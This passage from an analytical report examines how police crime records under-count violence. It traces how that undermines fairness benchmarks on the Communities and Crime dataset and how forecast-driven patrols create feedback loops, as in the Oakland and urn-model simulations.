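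The preliminary results do allow a rough comparison with police records. In the survey, violent crime other than simple assault fell by 25%, from 9.9 to 7.4 victimisations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports a 9.3% fall in violent crime recorded by police. The difference could mean that police nationally recorded a larger share of violence in 2025 than in 2024, but the survey is too imprecise to confirm a change, even with more than 150,000 interviews. If the two years are treated as independent samples, the survey's standard errors are compatible with a fall of anywhere between about 3% and 48%, a range that includes the FBI's figure.

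The gap in reporting between urban and rural residents is much wider for rape and sexual assault than for violent crime as a whole. The Office of Justice Programs reports that, from 2020 to 2023, police learned of 13% of these offences when the victim lived in an urban area, 29% in a suburban area and 52% in a rural one. If an urban and a rural community had the same true rate of these offences, and police recorded every report, the recorded rate would be four times as high in the rural community. These categories are too broad to help much in correcting a particular neighbourhood's records. That would take a victim survey with results for each district, such as Bogotá's.

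Even if victims of each crime were equally willing to report it everywhere, police would record different shares of the violence in towns with different mixes of crime. For example, suppose two towns each have a true rate of 600 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, and police record exactly the national share of each offence. In the first town, half of the crimes are robberies and half are aggravated assaults, so police record 219 robberies and 207 assaults, or 426 crimes. In the second, 150 are rapes and 450 are aggravated assaults, so police record 36 rapes and about 311 assaults, or 347 crimes. The median cut-off in the Communities and Crime dataset was 374, so the first town would count as high-crime and the second as low-crime, even though the second has more rape and the same overall rate of violence.

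### Writing the report and choosing the category

After a call, an officer may decide that no crime took place, write no report, or treat several offences as one. These decisions are hard to audit because a reviewer has nothing to read when a report is missing. The inspector general recommended that Washington's police periodically compare emergency calls with the reports that followed. The department accepted all the other recommendations but not this one. It argued that operators sort calls into broad categories without legal training, so differences are to be expected once an officer has investigated. The inspectors replied that they were not treating every difference as an error, but wanted a way to find offences that had been called in but were missing from the crime records. Without the comparison, the department's new review staff can correct a crime's category but will have trouble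 finding crimes that were never recorded.

Even an honest officer can find it hard to choose a category. An attack with pepper spray may be a simple assault under Washington's criminal code but is an aggravated assault under the FBI's rules. The code also has intermediate offences, such as felony assault, that the daily crime report leaves out. A commander agreed with the House committee's staff that assaults with a dangerous weapon could appear to fall only because officers were using the felony assault category more.

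The counting rules differ too. Washington's public data count each incident once, under its most serious offence, while the FBI's system counts victims, so a shooting that wounds three people can be one crime locally and three in the national data. In FactCheck.org's *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), crime analyst Jeff Asher said he believed Washington was under-reporting crime on its public website but saw no such problem in the data it sent to the FBI. He added that the public data probably overstated the fall in crime. A model trained on the website's data could therefore learn a different trend from one trained on the FBI's, for the same city and years.

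The two sources disagree in many other cities too. The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank that tracks crime in large cities, leaves out a city's figures for an offence when they differ from the FBI's by 25%. Its mid-2025 report left out aggravated assault for 19 of 42 cities. Some differences may disappear when cities finalise their counts. But most recorded violent crimes in the United States are aggravated assaults, so a problem with this category affects the whole violent crime rate.

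### A formula for the recorded rate

Suppose that 100 aggravated assaults take place in a town. Victims and witnesses report 69 of them, officers write up 62, and 55 of those reports end up in the right category. (The 69 is the national figure and the other two numbers are invented.) The recorded share is then 55%. Officers may also come across assaults that nobody would have reported. Adding these gives a simple model:

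recorded rate = true rate × recorded share + discovered crime.

The recorded share here covers only offences that victims or witnesses report, and discovered crime covers the extra offences that police find themselves, so nothing is counted twice. Two invented towns, Fenton and Garley, have the same amount of violence and, to begin with, no discovered crime. Garley's residents report more of the violence, and its police lose fewer of the reported cases before recording them.

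| Town | True rate | Recorded share | Recorded rate | Label with a cut-off of 374 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton | 600 | 55% | 330 | low |
| Garley | 600 | 75% | 450 | high |

Garley gets the high-crime label because its records are more complete. Fenton would have to be considerably more violent than Garley to rank equally with it. The two recorded rates are equal when

Fenton's true rate ÷ Garley's true rate = 75% ÷ 55% ≈ 1.36,

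so Fenton could have up to 36% more violence than Garley and still appear safer.

Under the formula, under-recording does not change median labels if it is equal everywhere. If every town's recorded rate is c times its true rate, the median is also multiplied by c, so the same towns are above it whether c is 90% or 20%. Adding the same amount of discovered crime to every town's rate would not change the labels either, because the median would rise by the same amount. Equal under-recording can change labels based on a fixed cut-off. If police everywhere recorded half of all violence, a town would need a true rate above 748 to exceed a cut-off of 374.

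A few newly discovered crimes can change an area's label. An extra 45 recorded assaults per 100,000 residents would raise Fenton's rate from 330 to 375, just over the cut-off. In a town of 22,800 people, about the median size in the Communities and Crime dataset, that is about ten assaults a year. Fenton would then have the same label as Garley, which is correct because the two towns are equally violent. If the ten extra assaults were recorded in Garley instead, the gap between the towns' recorded rates would widen, although their actual levels of violence are the same. Extra patrols can therefore make the data better or worse, depending on how complete an area's records already were.

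### Where police go and whether residents call

The formula doesn't show whether police presence and residents' willingness to call differ between areas. Researchers have found ways to measure both without using crime reports.

*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) used anonymised phone location data to track more than 10,000 likely police officers in 21 large US cities. The researchers identified them by their phones' visits to police stations. The officers spent more time in Black neighbourhoods, even after the researchers adjusted for population density, social conditions and crime. This difference in police presence was associated with about half of the racial disparity in arrests.

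This is strong evidence that police in some areas have more opportunities to discover crime than crime levels there would explain. It does not show how many violent offences the extra officers recorded. They may have added more drug and public-order arrests than assaults to the record. Their presence may also have prevented some violence or made it easier for victims to get help. The adjustment for crime is also imperfect, because no one has a complete measure of the crime to which police might be responding.

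Willingness to call is harder to measure, because a fall in calls could mean there was less crime. *Police Violence Reduces Civilian Cooperation and Engagement with Law Enforcement* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2021) compares emergency calls with gunshots picked up by acoustic sensors, which register a shot whether or not anyone phones the police. If calls drop while the number of detected shots stays the same, residents have probably become less willing to call. In eight US cities, the ratio of calls to detected gunshots fell sharply after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 and stayed lower for several months.

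The measure is indirect. Sensors can mistake fireworks for gunfire, and a neighbour's decision to ignore a distant bang differs from a victim's decision not to report an assault. Still, the timing of the drop suggests that police conduct affects how much crime residents report. If so, recorded crime can fall after an incident that makes people trust the police less, even if the number of offences stays the same.

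Ang and colleagues found that the ratio fell in both white and non-white neighbourhoods. If reporting had dropped by the same proportion everywhere, the median labels within each city would not have changed. The labels would be wrong if reporting dropped more in some neighbourhoods than in others, or if researchers compared cities where trust in the police had fallen by different amounts.

### How well the records measure violence

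The best argument for using police records is that serious violence usually has a victim who wants help. Victims or witnesses report most robberies and aggravated assaults, so patrols affect these figures less than they affect drug arrests, which depend heavily on where officers look. A model that predicts robbery also avoids most of the uncertainty over whether an assault was simple or aggravated.

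Homicide is the hardest violent crime to hide, because there is usually a body and other institutions count the dead. Asher told FactCheck.org that Washington's public murder figures were nearly identical to those it sent to the FBI. Their trend also closely followed the trends in the Gun Violence Archive, an independent database, and in the city health department's data on firearm injuries. Homicides in the city fell by 32% from 2023 to 2024, and all recorded violent crime fell by 35%. Washington almost certainly became less violent, even if downgraded reports exaggerated the improvement.

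Asher also noted that robberies fell fairly uniformly across the city's police districts, which makes it unlikely that one commander was responsible. A uniform drop could reflect a real decline or a department-wide practice. Either way, the ranking of districts by robbery would change little. The internal investigation's findings about the 7th District suggest that the same isn't true of assaults.

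Even homicide counts depend on definitions. For 2025, Washington's public data had 126 homicides and the FBI's had 116, and the inspector general considered both figures correct under their own rules. Homicides are also rare, which is a bigger problem for area-level prediction. At a rate of 5 per 100,000, a town of 22,800 people has about one a year, so a single killing could decide the town's label. Homicide counts are the most trustworthy figure, but they are of little use for comparing small places unless researchers combine many years.

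Some predictive models use arrests instead of reported crimes. For violent offences, their builders can argue that an arrest usually follows a victim's complaint and so reflects real offending better than a drug arrest does. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Many of these records describe the offender's race even when police arrested no one, so the researchers could compare how often police arrested Black and white offenders.

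In the study, the racial gap in the likelihood of arrest varied in size and direction with the circumstances of the offence. Arrest data overstate the share of violence that Black people commit where police are more likely to arrest Black offenders, and understate it where police are more likely to arrest white offenders. Researchers therefore can't correct arrest data by adjusting every figure in the same direction. The study also can't measure violence that never reached the police, because all of its incidents came from police records.

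Fogliato and colleagues also found that the likelihood of arrest varied widely from place to place, which matters more for area-level prediction than the racial gap does. Suppose two towns each record 400 violent crimes per 100,000 residents, and police make an arrest in 30% of cases in one and 50% in the other. The towns would have 120 and 200 arrests per 100,000 residents. A label based on arrests would make the second town look much more violent only because its police caught more of the offenders.

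## What fairness methods learn from the median label

Police departments differ in how much violence they record, but researchers who test fairness methods on the Communities and Crime dataset have only its police records to use as the right answers. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, where they call the recorded outcome the "ground truth". Using the records this way works well enough for some research questions, but for others a wrong record can make an unfair model look fair.

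### What fairness costs in accuracy

Most of the experiments measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to treat groups of communities more equally. Fair Normalizing Flows, a method by Balunović and colleagues, is designed to remove information about race from the data before anyone trains a model on them. It replaces each community's features with new numbers, called a representation, using a different function for each of two racial groups. Training adjusts the functions until the two groups' numbers look alike. Someone who later builds a classifier from those numbers can then learn little about race, even by trying.

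The statistical distance between the groups, Δ, measures how alike the numbers are. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. It also limits what any classifier can do:

best possible balanced accuracy at guessing the group = (1 + Δ) ÷ 2

largest possible gap between the shares of the two groups predicted "high" = Δ.

On the crime data, the method reduced the distance from 1.00 to 0.23. At 0.23, the best possible guess about a community's group has a balanced accuracy of 61.5%, where 50% is chance. Accuracy at predicting the median label fell from 85% to 69%.

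Much of that loss comes from the labels and would occur with any method. Balunović and colleagues report that 71% of the communities in one group are high-crime and 18% in the other. Since half of all communities are high-crime, the groups must make up about 60% and 40% of the data. A classifier that matched every label would have a gap of 53 percentage points between the groups, but the representation limits the gap to 23. Closing the other 30 points changes the fewest predictions if all the changes are made in the smaller group, where 30% of the communities is 12% of the total. So even an otherwise perfect classifier would contradict about 12% of the labels, and these contradictions are mistakes only if the labels were right.

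A comparison of two groups can also miss unfairness within them. A model might wrongly flag equal shares of mostly Black and mostly white towns, while all of its mistakes about Black towns fall on the poorest ones. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, therefore searched for the worst-treated subgroup among all those that a weighted sum of 18 race-related columns could pick out. Their program fits a classifier, finds the subgroup with the most unequal false positive rate, adds a penalty for that inequality and fits the classifier again, thousands of times over. It scores unfairness as

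(share of all communities that are low-crime and in the subgroup) × (gap between the subgroup's false positive rate and the overall rate).

An unfairness score of 0.025 could mean a 10-point gap for a quarter of the communities. The classifier got about 21% of communities wrong with no unfairness, and about 12% wrong at a score of 0.025. These figures can't be compared with results on the median label, because Kearns and colleagues labelled only the top 30% of communities as high-crime. They also tested the classifier on the same communities it was trained on, so it might do worse on new ones.

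Berk and colleagues predicted the crime rate itself rather than a high-crime label. One of their penalties pairs each community in one racial group with communities in the other. It applies when the model predicts different rates for two paired communities with similar recorded rates. On the crime data, prediction error rose steadily as they strengthened this penalty.

Under-recording can make a fairness penalty pair communities whose true rates are very different. Of the five invented towns in the first section, Carrow, which is mostly Black, has a recorded rate of 270, and Denby, which is mostly white, has 200. Berk and colleagues' formula weights a pair by e^(−d²), where d is the difference between their rates in standard deviations, so this pair gets a weight of about 0.6. The towns' true rates are 900 and 400, which would give a weight close to zero. The penalty would therefore push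 the model to treat Carrow, a very violent town, like Denby, the least violent of the five.

### Learning from ten communities

Fair-MAML is meant for cases where a state may have too few communities to train a fair model from scratch. Slack and colleagues tested it with a separate median for each state. They trained a neural network on 25 states, then adjusted it to a new state with ten communities. They counted a community as protected if Black residents were its largest or second-largest racial group.

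In one held-out state, a version trained for demographic parity was 69% accurate. Protected communities received the "positive outcome" at 87% of the rate for the others, where 100% would be parity. Another version, trained for equal opportunity (the half of equalised odds that compares true positive rates), was 64% accurate, and the protected group's true positive rate was 63% of the other group's. Both accuracies were above the 50% expected from guessing, but a state in this experiment could have as few as ten communities left for testing, in which case the prediction for a single community would change the accuracy by ten percentage points.

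The method also depends on which outcome is positive. Its penalty for demographic parity is

1 − (average predicted probability of the positive outcome among protected communities),

so training pushes that probability up. In an experiment on reoffending, the positive outcome was a low-risk rating, and the penalty helped Black defendants. For the crime data, neither this paper nor its earlier version, Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019), in *Fair Meta-Learning*, specifies which label is positive. If it is "high-crime", the penalty teaches the model to call more Black communities high-crime. Whether that would help or harm them depends on whether the label brings services or street stops.

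Slack and colleagues also looked for changes in a state's averages that would make the adapted model unfair. They shifted the averages at random 2,000 times and fitted a simple scoring rule to the results. The rule predicts that the model will fail demographic parity once the average number of police officers per community rises by about 28, from 77, if nothing else changes. It was right in 71% of tests. But the experiment changed police numbers without changing the crime labels. In a real state, more officers might discover more crime, which would change the labels.

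### Which communities count as minority

These studies divide the same dataset into racial groups in very different ways.

| Study | Target | Racial grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Balunović and colleagues | above the median | one-fifth of the white share, compared with the Black, Asian and Hispanic shares |
| Slack and colleagues, Fair-MAML | above the state median | Black residents are the largest or second-largest group |
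| Slack and colleagues, *Fooling LIME and SHAP* | above the median | white share, as a number |
| Kearns and colleagues | top 30% | subgroups based on 18 race-related columns |
| Berk and colleagues | crime rate | Black share higher than each other group's share, as described |

Suppose a town is 76% white, 16% Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. Fair-MAML would count it as protected because Black residents are the second-largest group. Balunović and colleagues' rule would also put it in the minority group, because the Black share is more than one-fifth of the white share (15.2%). The rule that Berk and colleagues describe would put it in the majority group. Fair-MAML would also count a town that was 96% white and 2% Black as protected if each of the remaining groups were smaller than 2%.

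Such a broad definition can hide how a model treats mostly Black towns. In a protected group of 40 towns, for example, 10 might be mostly Black and 30 mostly white. A model that flags all 10 mostly Black towns and 12 of the mostly white ones flags 55% of the group. If it also flags 50% of unprotected towns, the two groups' rates look almost equal, even though it flags mostly Black towns at twice the rate of unprotected ones.

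Berk and colleagues' grouping has a more basic problem, which is that their appendix misdescribes the variables. It describes *blackPerCap* as the percentage of Black people in a community and compares it with *whitePerCap* and similar variables for other groups, but according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, these variables are per-capita incomes. If the code followed the appendix, the 227 communities in the smaller group were places where Black residents had a higher scaled income than other groups, whatever their share of the population. A higher scaled income does not necessarily mean a higher actual income, because scaled values in different columns are not comparable. The documentation uses *blackPerCap* and *whitePerCap* as its example of this.

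The mistake may be only in the appendix, and the code may have used the right columns. If it didn't, the results for this dataset provide little evidence about fairness to Black communities. Black residents' income and their share of the population even correlate with recorded crime in opposite directions (−0.28 and 0.63). The mistake would not affect the paper's mathematics or its results on five other datasets.

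The racial percentages have a scaling problem too. In the main version of the dataset, the average scaled values are 0.75 for the white share, 0.18 for the Black share and 0.15 for the Asian share. These add up to 1.08, but real shares could not total more than 1, because the census put each person in only one racial category and counted Hispanic origin separately. The Asian values are especially inflated because few communities had a large Asian population, and the scaling stretches a narrow range of percentages to fill the range from 0 to 1.

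If Balunović and colleagues took their shares directly from this scaled version, their rule compared numbers on different scales. Consider a town that is 90% white and 5% Asian. One-fifth of the actual white share is 18%, well above the Asian share. But if an Asian share of 20% were scaled to 1, 5% would become 0.25. The white share might stay near 0.90, and one-fifth of that is 0.18. The Asian figure would then be larger, and the town would switch to the minority group. Using the unscaled version from the UCI Machine Learning Repository would avoid this problem.

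The paper's group codes also seem to contain an error. As printed, the 71% and 18% figures imply that whiter communities are more often high-crime, but in the dataset a larger white share correlates with less recorded crime (−0.68). One of the codes is probably reversed. That would not change the accuracy or the distance between the groups.

Scaling affects Kearns and colleagues' method less because their program sets a separate weight for each column and can compensate for different scales. Researchers can also use the percentages themselves instead of racial groups, as the R Project documentation does for the fairness package mentioned earlier.

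### A perfect score on wrong records

Even with correct racial groups, a fairness test can fail if the crime labels are wrong, as the vacancy rule showed in the first section. Suppose there are 100 communities in group A and 100 in group B, and 50 in each group are truly high-crime. Police under-record violence in ten of the high-crime communities in A, so these are labeled "low". In B, heavy patrols discover so much crime that ten of the less violent communities are labeled "high". Half of the 200 communities still have the high-crime label, so the total doesn't reveal the errors.

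A model that matches the records perfectly gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted high-crime | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| True positive rate, using records | 40 of 40 (1.0) | 60 of 60 (1.0) |
| False positive rate, using records | 0 of 60 (0) | 0 of 40 (0) |
| True positive rate, using the truth | 40 of 50 (0.8) | 50 of 50 (1.0) |
| False positive rate, using the truth | 0 of 50 (0) | 10 of 50 (0.2) |

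Measured against the records, the model is 100% accurate and satisfies equalised odds. Measured against actual violence, it is 90% accurate, with all of its missed violence in A and all of its false alarms in B. If a city used the predictions to fund violence prevention, ten violent communities in A would get no funding. If it used them to send patrols, ten communities in B would get patrols that their level of violence did not justify.

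More data with the same recording errors would not help. Even with 200,000 communities, the model would learn the same pattern, and an auditor would get a more precise but still misleading measure of its fairness. The auditor needs independent evidence about violence, such as a victim survey or hospital records.

### What demographic parity would do

Demographic parity compares only the predictions, so wrong labels cannot affect the measurement itself. It would detect a disparity in this example, where the model flags 40% of A and 60% of B even though the two groups have equal numbers of violent communities.

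Acting on the alarm is harder. To reach parity at 50% each, a method has to add ten flags in A and remove ten in B, and the records offer no direct guide to which communities those should be. The outcome depends on the choice:

| Predictions | Accuracy on records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the records | 100% | 90% |
| Parity, changing the 20 wrongly labelled communities | 90% | 100% |
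| Parity, choosing the 20 changes at random | 90% | about 83% |
| Parity, changing 20 correctly labelled communities | 90% | 80% |

In the random case, ten of the 60 unflagged communities in A are truly violent, so ten random additions would find fewer than two of them on average. Random removals in B would do equally badly. A researcher with only the records would see accuracy drop by ten points in all three parity cases and might attribute the drop to fairness, even though true accuracy rises by ten points in one of them.

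Demographic parity does worse when groups have different amounts of violence. Suppose that 60 communities in group A and 40 in group B are high-crime. Forcing a perfect classifier to flag 50 in each group would leave ten high-crime communities in A unflagged and flag ten less violent communities in B. If flagged communities received help for victims, demographic parity would take help from the group with more victims.

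Recording errors could also hide the difference completely. If police under-recorded crime in ten of A's 60 violent communities, so that they fell below the cut-off, and discovered enough extra crime in ten of B's less violent communities to push them above it, the records would show 50 high-crime communities in each group. A model that matched the records would satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds, and an auditor would have no reason to look further. But the model would miss one in six of A's violent communities and none of B's.

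Neither criterion can therefore replace an independent measure of violence. Demographic parity is more useful for flagging problems when there is good reason to believe the groups have similar true rates, while equalised odds is the better test when the labels are trustworthy.

### Moving the cut-off

A fairness result can also change when a researcher moves the cut-off between high and low. The clearest demonstration is *Retiring Adult* (2021), in which Ding, Hardt and colleagues re-examined a widely used census dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. When they moved that cut-off, the gaps between groups changed, and so did the amount of accuracy that fairness methods lost in narrowing them.

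None of the crime experiments above repeats this test with only the cut-off changed. A simple example shows why the result could change. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 communities, 50 of them above the median, but the 60 communities with the highest rates include 40 from A and 20 from B. A model that predicted every label correctly would satisfy demographic parity with a median label, but with a top-30% label it would flag A's communities twice as often as B's.

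The table below gives a rough check on how recording errors affect the labels at each cut-off. It uses the dataset's frequency table to estimate how many high-crime communities would fall below the cut-off if their recorded rates were 10% lower, assuming that communities are spread evenly within each band.

| Cut-off on the scale | High-crime communities | Would fall below with 10% less recorded crime |
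|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (median) | about 997 | about 71 (7%) |
| 0.28 (top 30%) | about 598 | about 66 (11%) |
| 0.70 | 122 | about 32 (26%) |

Suppose that police under-record crime by an extra 10% in one racial group only, and that both groups have the same spread of crime rates. A model that matched the records would miss about 7% of that group's high-crime communities with a median label, but about 26% with a cut-off of 0.70. The gap between the two groups' true positive rates would therefore be about 7 points with the median label and 26 with the cut-off, even though the policing is the same. The smaller gap is an advantage of the median label, but real groups don't have the same spread of crime rates, so the actual gaps could be larger or smaller.

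### What a benchmark can still show

Researchers can reply that a benchmark exists to compare algorithms, and that a wrong label harms no one because police don't use a town's 1995 label in a machine-learning paper to decide where to send patrols.

This reply works for findings that do not depend on the labels. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* reports one such finding, from a test in which Slack and colleagues disguised a classifier that used only race. LIME and SHAP, two explanation methods, estimate each feature's importance by altering a model's inputs and measuring how its predictions change. With the simplest disguise, both methods ranked an irrelevant feature first for every community in the test set. The disguise worked less well against SHAP in other respects. A version with two irrelevant features displaced race from first place in only 71% of communities, and the disguised classifiers built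 for SHAP made the same prediction as the original classifier for only 75% of communities.

Slack and colleagues report no accuracy on the crime label for this classifier, and their result would be the same if every crime label were wrong. Balunović and colleagues calculate limits on guessing a community's group. These limits also don't depend on the crime labels, but they do depend on the racial grouping and on a good estimate of how the features are distributed. Kearns and colleagues' finding that their program usually settles within about 8,000 rounds is also about computation.

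Comparisons of accuracy can survive wrong labels too, if the errors are random. Suppose that each label has the same probability e of being wrong, regardless of the community's features or the model's prediction. A model with true accuracy a then has an expected accuracy on the records of

e + (1 − 2e) × a.

With 10% of labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82%, and one with 80% would score 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. The ranking stays the same for any error rate below 50%, apart from chance differences in a small test set.

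The formula fails when errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as under-recording in one racial group. In the 200-community example, a model that matches the records scores 100% and one that matches the truth scores 90%, so the benchmark ranks them in the wrong order. The model that matches the truth would also appear to violate equalised odds, with true positive rates of 1.0 in A and 0.83 in B, and false positive rates of 0.17 in A and 0 in B. An algorithm that is better at finding patterns in the records would have an advantage because it learned the police's errors.

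The reply is also weaker when researchers draw conclusions about policing. Berk and colleagues warn that if police departments used such predictions to allocate officers, it would be unfair for the model to work much better for violent white communities than for violent nonwhite ones. The concern is reasonable, but their data cannot show which communities were truly violent. The same limit applies to any claim that a method makes crime prediction fair with a certain loss of accuracy.

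Researchers could test how much recording bias affects comparisons of fairness methods without collecting new crime data. They could lower the recorded rates of one group of communities by 10% or 20%, recompute the median labels, retrain the methods and see whether their ranking changes. They could then score each method against the original labels, treating those as correct. The original labels would still contain errors, but the experiment would show which methods reproduce a known recording bias.

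## Oakland and Baltimore: simulations of patrols sent by a forecast

When a police department follows forecasts, new records from its patrols can start a feedback loop, which cannot happen with the fixed 1995 records in the Communities and Crime dataset. Researchers have studied such loops mainly by simulation. They run a forecasting algorithm on a city's records, assume what the patrols would find, and add those results to the data.

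### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) wanted to compare police records with an independent measure of crime in the same city. They chose drug offences because people report their drug use in public-health surveys.

Lum and Isaac used police records from Oakland, California, for 2010 and 2011. Their article calls the records arrests, but they also include reports that led to no arrest, according to *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation. About 65% of the incidents concerned drug possession. For comparison, Lum and Isaac generated a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents who match the city's demographics. They then used a 2011 national survey on drug use to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid.

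The police records are concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The survey-based map instead shows drug use spread across Oakland, roughly in line with population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records. PredPol's developers had published it in a journal, and it treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. The predicted rate for a square on a given day is

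background rate + the sum, over past recorded crimes, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime).

Here θ is the expected number of further crimes that each crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. With invented values of θ = 0.4 and ω = 0.2, a crime recorded yesterday adds 0.065 to today's forecast, and one recorded ten days ago adds 0.011. The algorithm also estimates the background rate from the records. Any offence that police record therefore raises the forecast, whether they learned of it from a call or because a patrol happened to be there.

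The algorithm produced a forecast for every day of 2011 and flagged the squares with the highest predicted rates. Black residents would have received targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups. Low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately.

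Every forecast in this part of the study used the real records, so there was no feedback. The disparity arose because the algorithm reproduced the existing pattern of drug enforcement.

### Letting the patrols add records

In a second run, Lum and Isaac increased the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The ratio of the predicted rate in flagged squares to the rate in unflagged squares rose well above its level in the first run, so the forecasts increasingly concentrated drug crime in the squares the algorithm had already flagged.

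The 20% is an assumption, since no one had measured how many drug offences an extra patrol in Oakland would record. The simulation shows that the algorithm does not dampen a feedback loop, but it can't show how strong a real one would be. The simulation also leaves out any crime that the patrols might deter.

The same 20% increase would make it hard for a neighbourhood to lose a high-crime label based on the median. Suppose police patrol every neighbourhood with that label, and two neighbourhoods on either side of the cut-off have recorded rates of 380 and 370. The patrols raise the first rate to 456 and leave the second at 370. The two would swap labels only if the first neighbourhood's rate without patrols fell below about 308, a drop of 19%.

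Critics have questioned the survey-based map because people don't always use drugs at home. HRDAG replies that most drug use takes place indoors, often in private homes, and that possession is less tied to street locations than dealing is. It adds, correctly, that the feedback result doesn't depend on the map. The second run only compares forecasts with other forecasts. The map also applies national survey results to local demographics, so it gives similar estimates for demographically similar areas and would miss a street drug market. Still, drug use would have to be extremely concentrated to explain a 200-fold gap in arrests.

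Another objection is that the study was hypothetical. The Markup (2021) notes that it used none of the forecasts PredPol had made for its customers, and a critic whose article appears in the AI Incident Database argued that PredPol does not predict drug crimes. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, answers that a PredPol lobbyist had listed drug crime among the company's predictions in emails with the San Francisco police. A federal forecasting contest with $1.2 million in prizes also included drug crimes. Oakland was a relevant choice because the city had budgeted $158,400 for PredPol over two years, according to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. The police cancelled the contract after an internal committee found no credible evidence that PredPol reduced crime. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that the city council banned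 predictive policing in January 2021.

### Why violence is a weaker case

Where officers look affects drug records more than records of violence. Isaac gives an example from New York, where police changed their strategy on public marijuana possession in the 1990s. Arrests rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, and their location shifted. Arrests by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57 in 2003, while those by the housing police rose from none in 1994 to 3,769. Public marijuana smoking is unlikely to have grown 21-fold or moved from the subway to housing projects.

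A patrol adds much less to robbery records than to drug records. Suppose an area has 100 drug offences and 100 robberies. Residents report one of the drug offences and 73 of the robberies, and a new patrol discovers 5% of the unreported offences. Recorded drug offences rise from one to about six, while recorded robberies rise from 73 to about 74. The patrol would therefore greatly change a forecast based on drug records but barely affect one based on robbery records.

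Some offences linked to violence are closer to the drug case. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a study of police technology in Britain, warns that arrests are an especially poor guide to offending when officers discover the offence themselves, for example through stop and search. It lists a knife-crime model from West Midlands Police among its examples of hot-spot forecasting. If such a model counted knives found in searches as well as stabbings, more searches would raise the forecast even if the number of stabbings stayed the same.

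### An urn with two colours

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out mathematically the long-run effect of a feedback loop. Their model has one police officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and visits the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime, so that an area with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the visits.

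Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should then get 11 of every 21 visits, or 52.4%. The table starts with 50 balls of each colour and shows the average result, with the forecast updated after every 1,000 visits to keep the arithmetic short.

| Round | Visits to A | Visits to B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of the urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
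| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 51.2% |
| 2 | 488 | 512 | 48.8 | 56.3 | 52.0% |
| 3 | 480 | 520 | 48.0 | 57.2 | 52.6% |
| 4 | 474 | 526 | 47.4 | 57.9 | 53.1% |

B's share passes the correct value in the third round and keeps rising. The officer finds more crime in B partly because B has more crime and partly because B gets more visits, and the urn can't separate the two causes. If x is B's current share of the urn, its share of the newly found crimes is

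1.1x ÷ (1.1x + 1 − x).

This is larger than x whenever x is between 0 and 1. The proportion of black is therefore always higher among the new balls than in the urn, and the mix never settles at 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues prove that the proportion of visits to the area with the higher rate tends to 100%, however small the difference in rates.

The proof describes the very long run, and the drift can be extremely slow. In this example, B's share would take an average of about 67,000 visits to reach 60%. That would take more than 180 years for one officer making one visit a day, but less than two years for a department making 100 a day. Old records slow the drift because each new ball changes the share less when the urn already holds more balls.

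Patrols shift faster when an algorithm discards old records. If the department used only the latest round of finds, the ratio of B's visits to A's would grow by 10% per round. B would get 52.4% of visits after one round, 72% after ten and 99% after fifty. PredPol also uses a limited period of records, which was the last 180 days in Ensign and colleagues' simulation.

### Equal areas and unequal patrols

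If the two areas have the same crime rate, chance decides the outcome. Take an urn with one ball of each colour, and suppose the officer happens to find the first crime in A. Two of the three balls are now red, so the next find has a two-thirds chance of being in A. If it is, the chance for the third find is three-quarters. The chance that the first three finds all come from A is therefore

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4,

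compared with 1/8 if the officer chose areas by tossing a coin.

In the long run, the share of red balls in the urn settles at a random value. That value follows a beta distribution, whose shape here depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of two identical areas ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

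More starting balls reduce the role of chance. With 50 of each colour, the final split has about a 95% chance of falling between 40:60 and 60:40. But a larger history also preserves any enforcement bias it contains. If police began with 90 records from A and 10 from B only because they had patrolled A more, A would get about 90% of the visits indefinitely. On average the feedback neither increases nor corrects the old bias, and the department never learns that the areas have the same crime rate.

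### Adding victim reports

Reports from residents reach the police whichever area the officer visits, so they pull the urn towards the true proportions. Ensign and colleagues give discovered and reported crimes weights that add up to 1. If B has the higher rate, A's long-run share of patrols is

(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ],

where s is A's share of reported crime and

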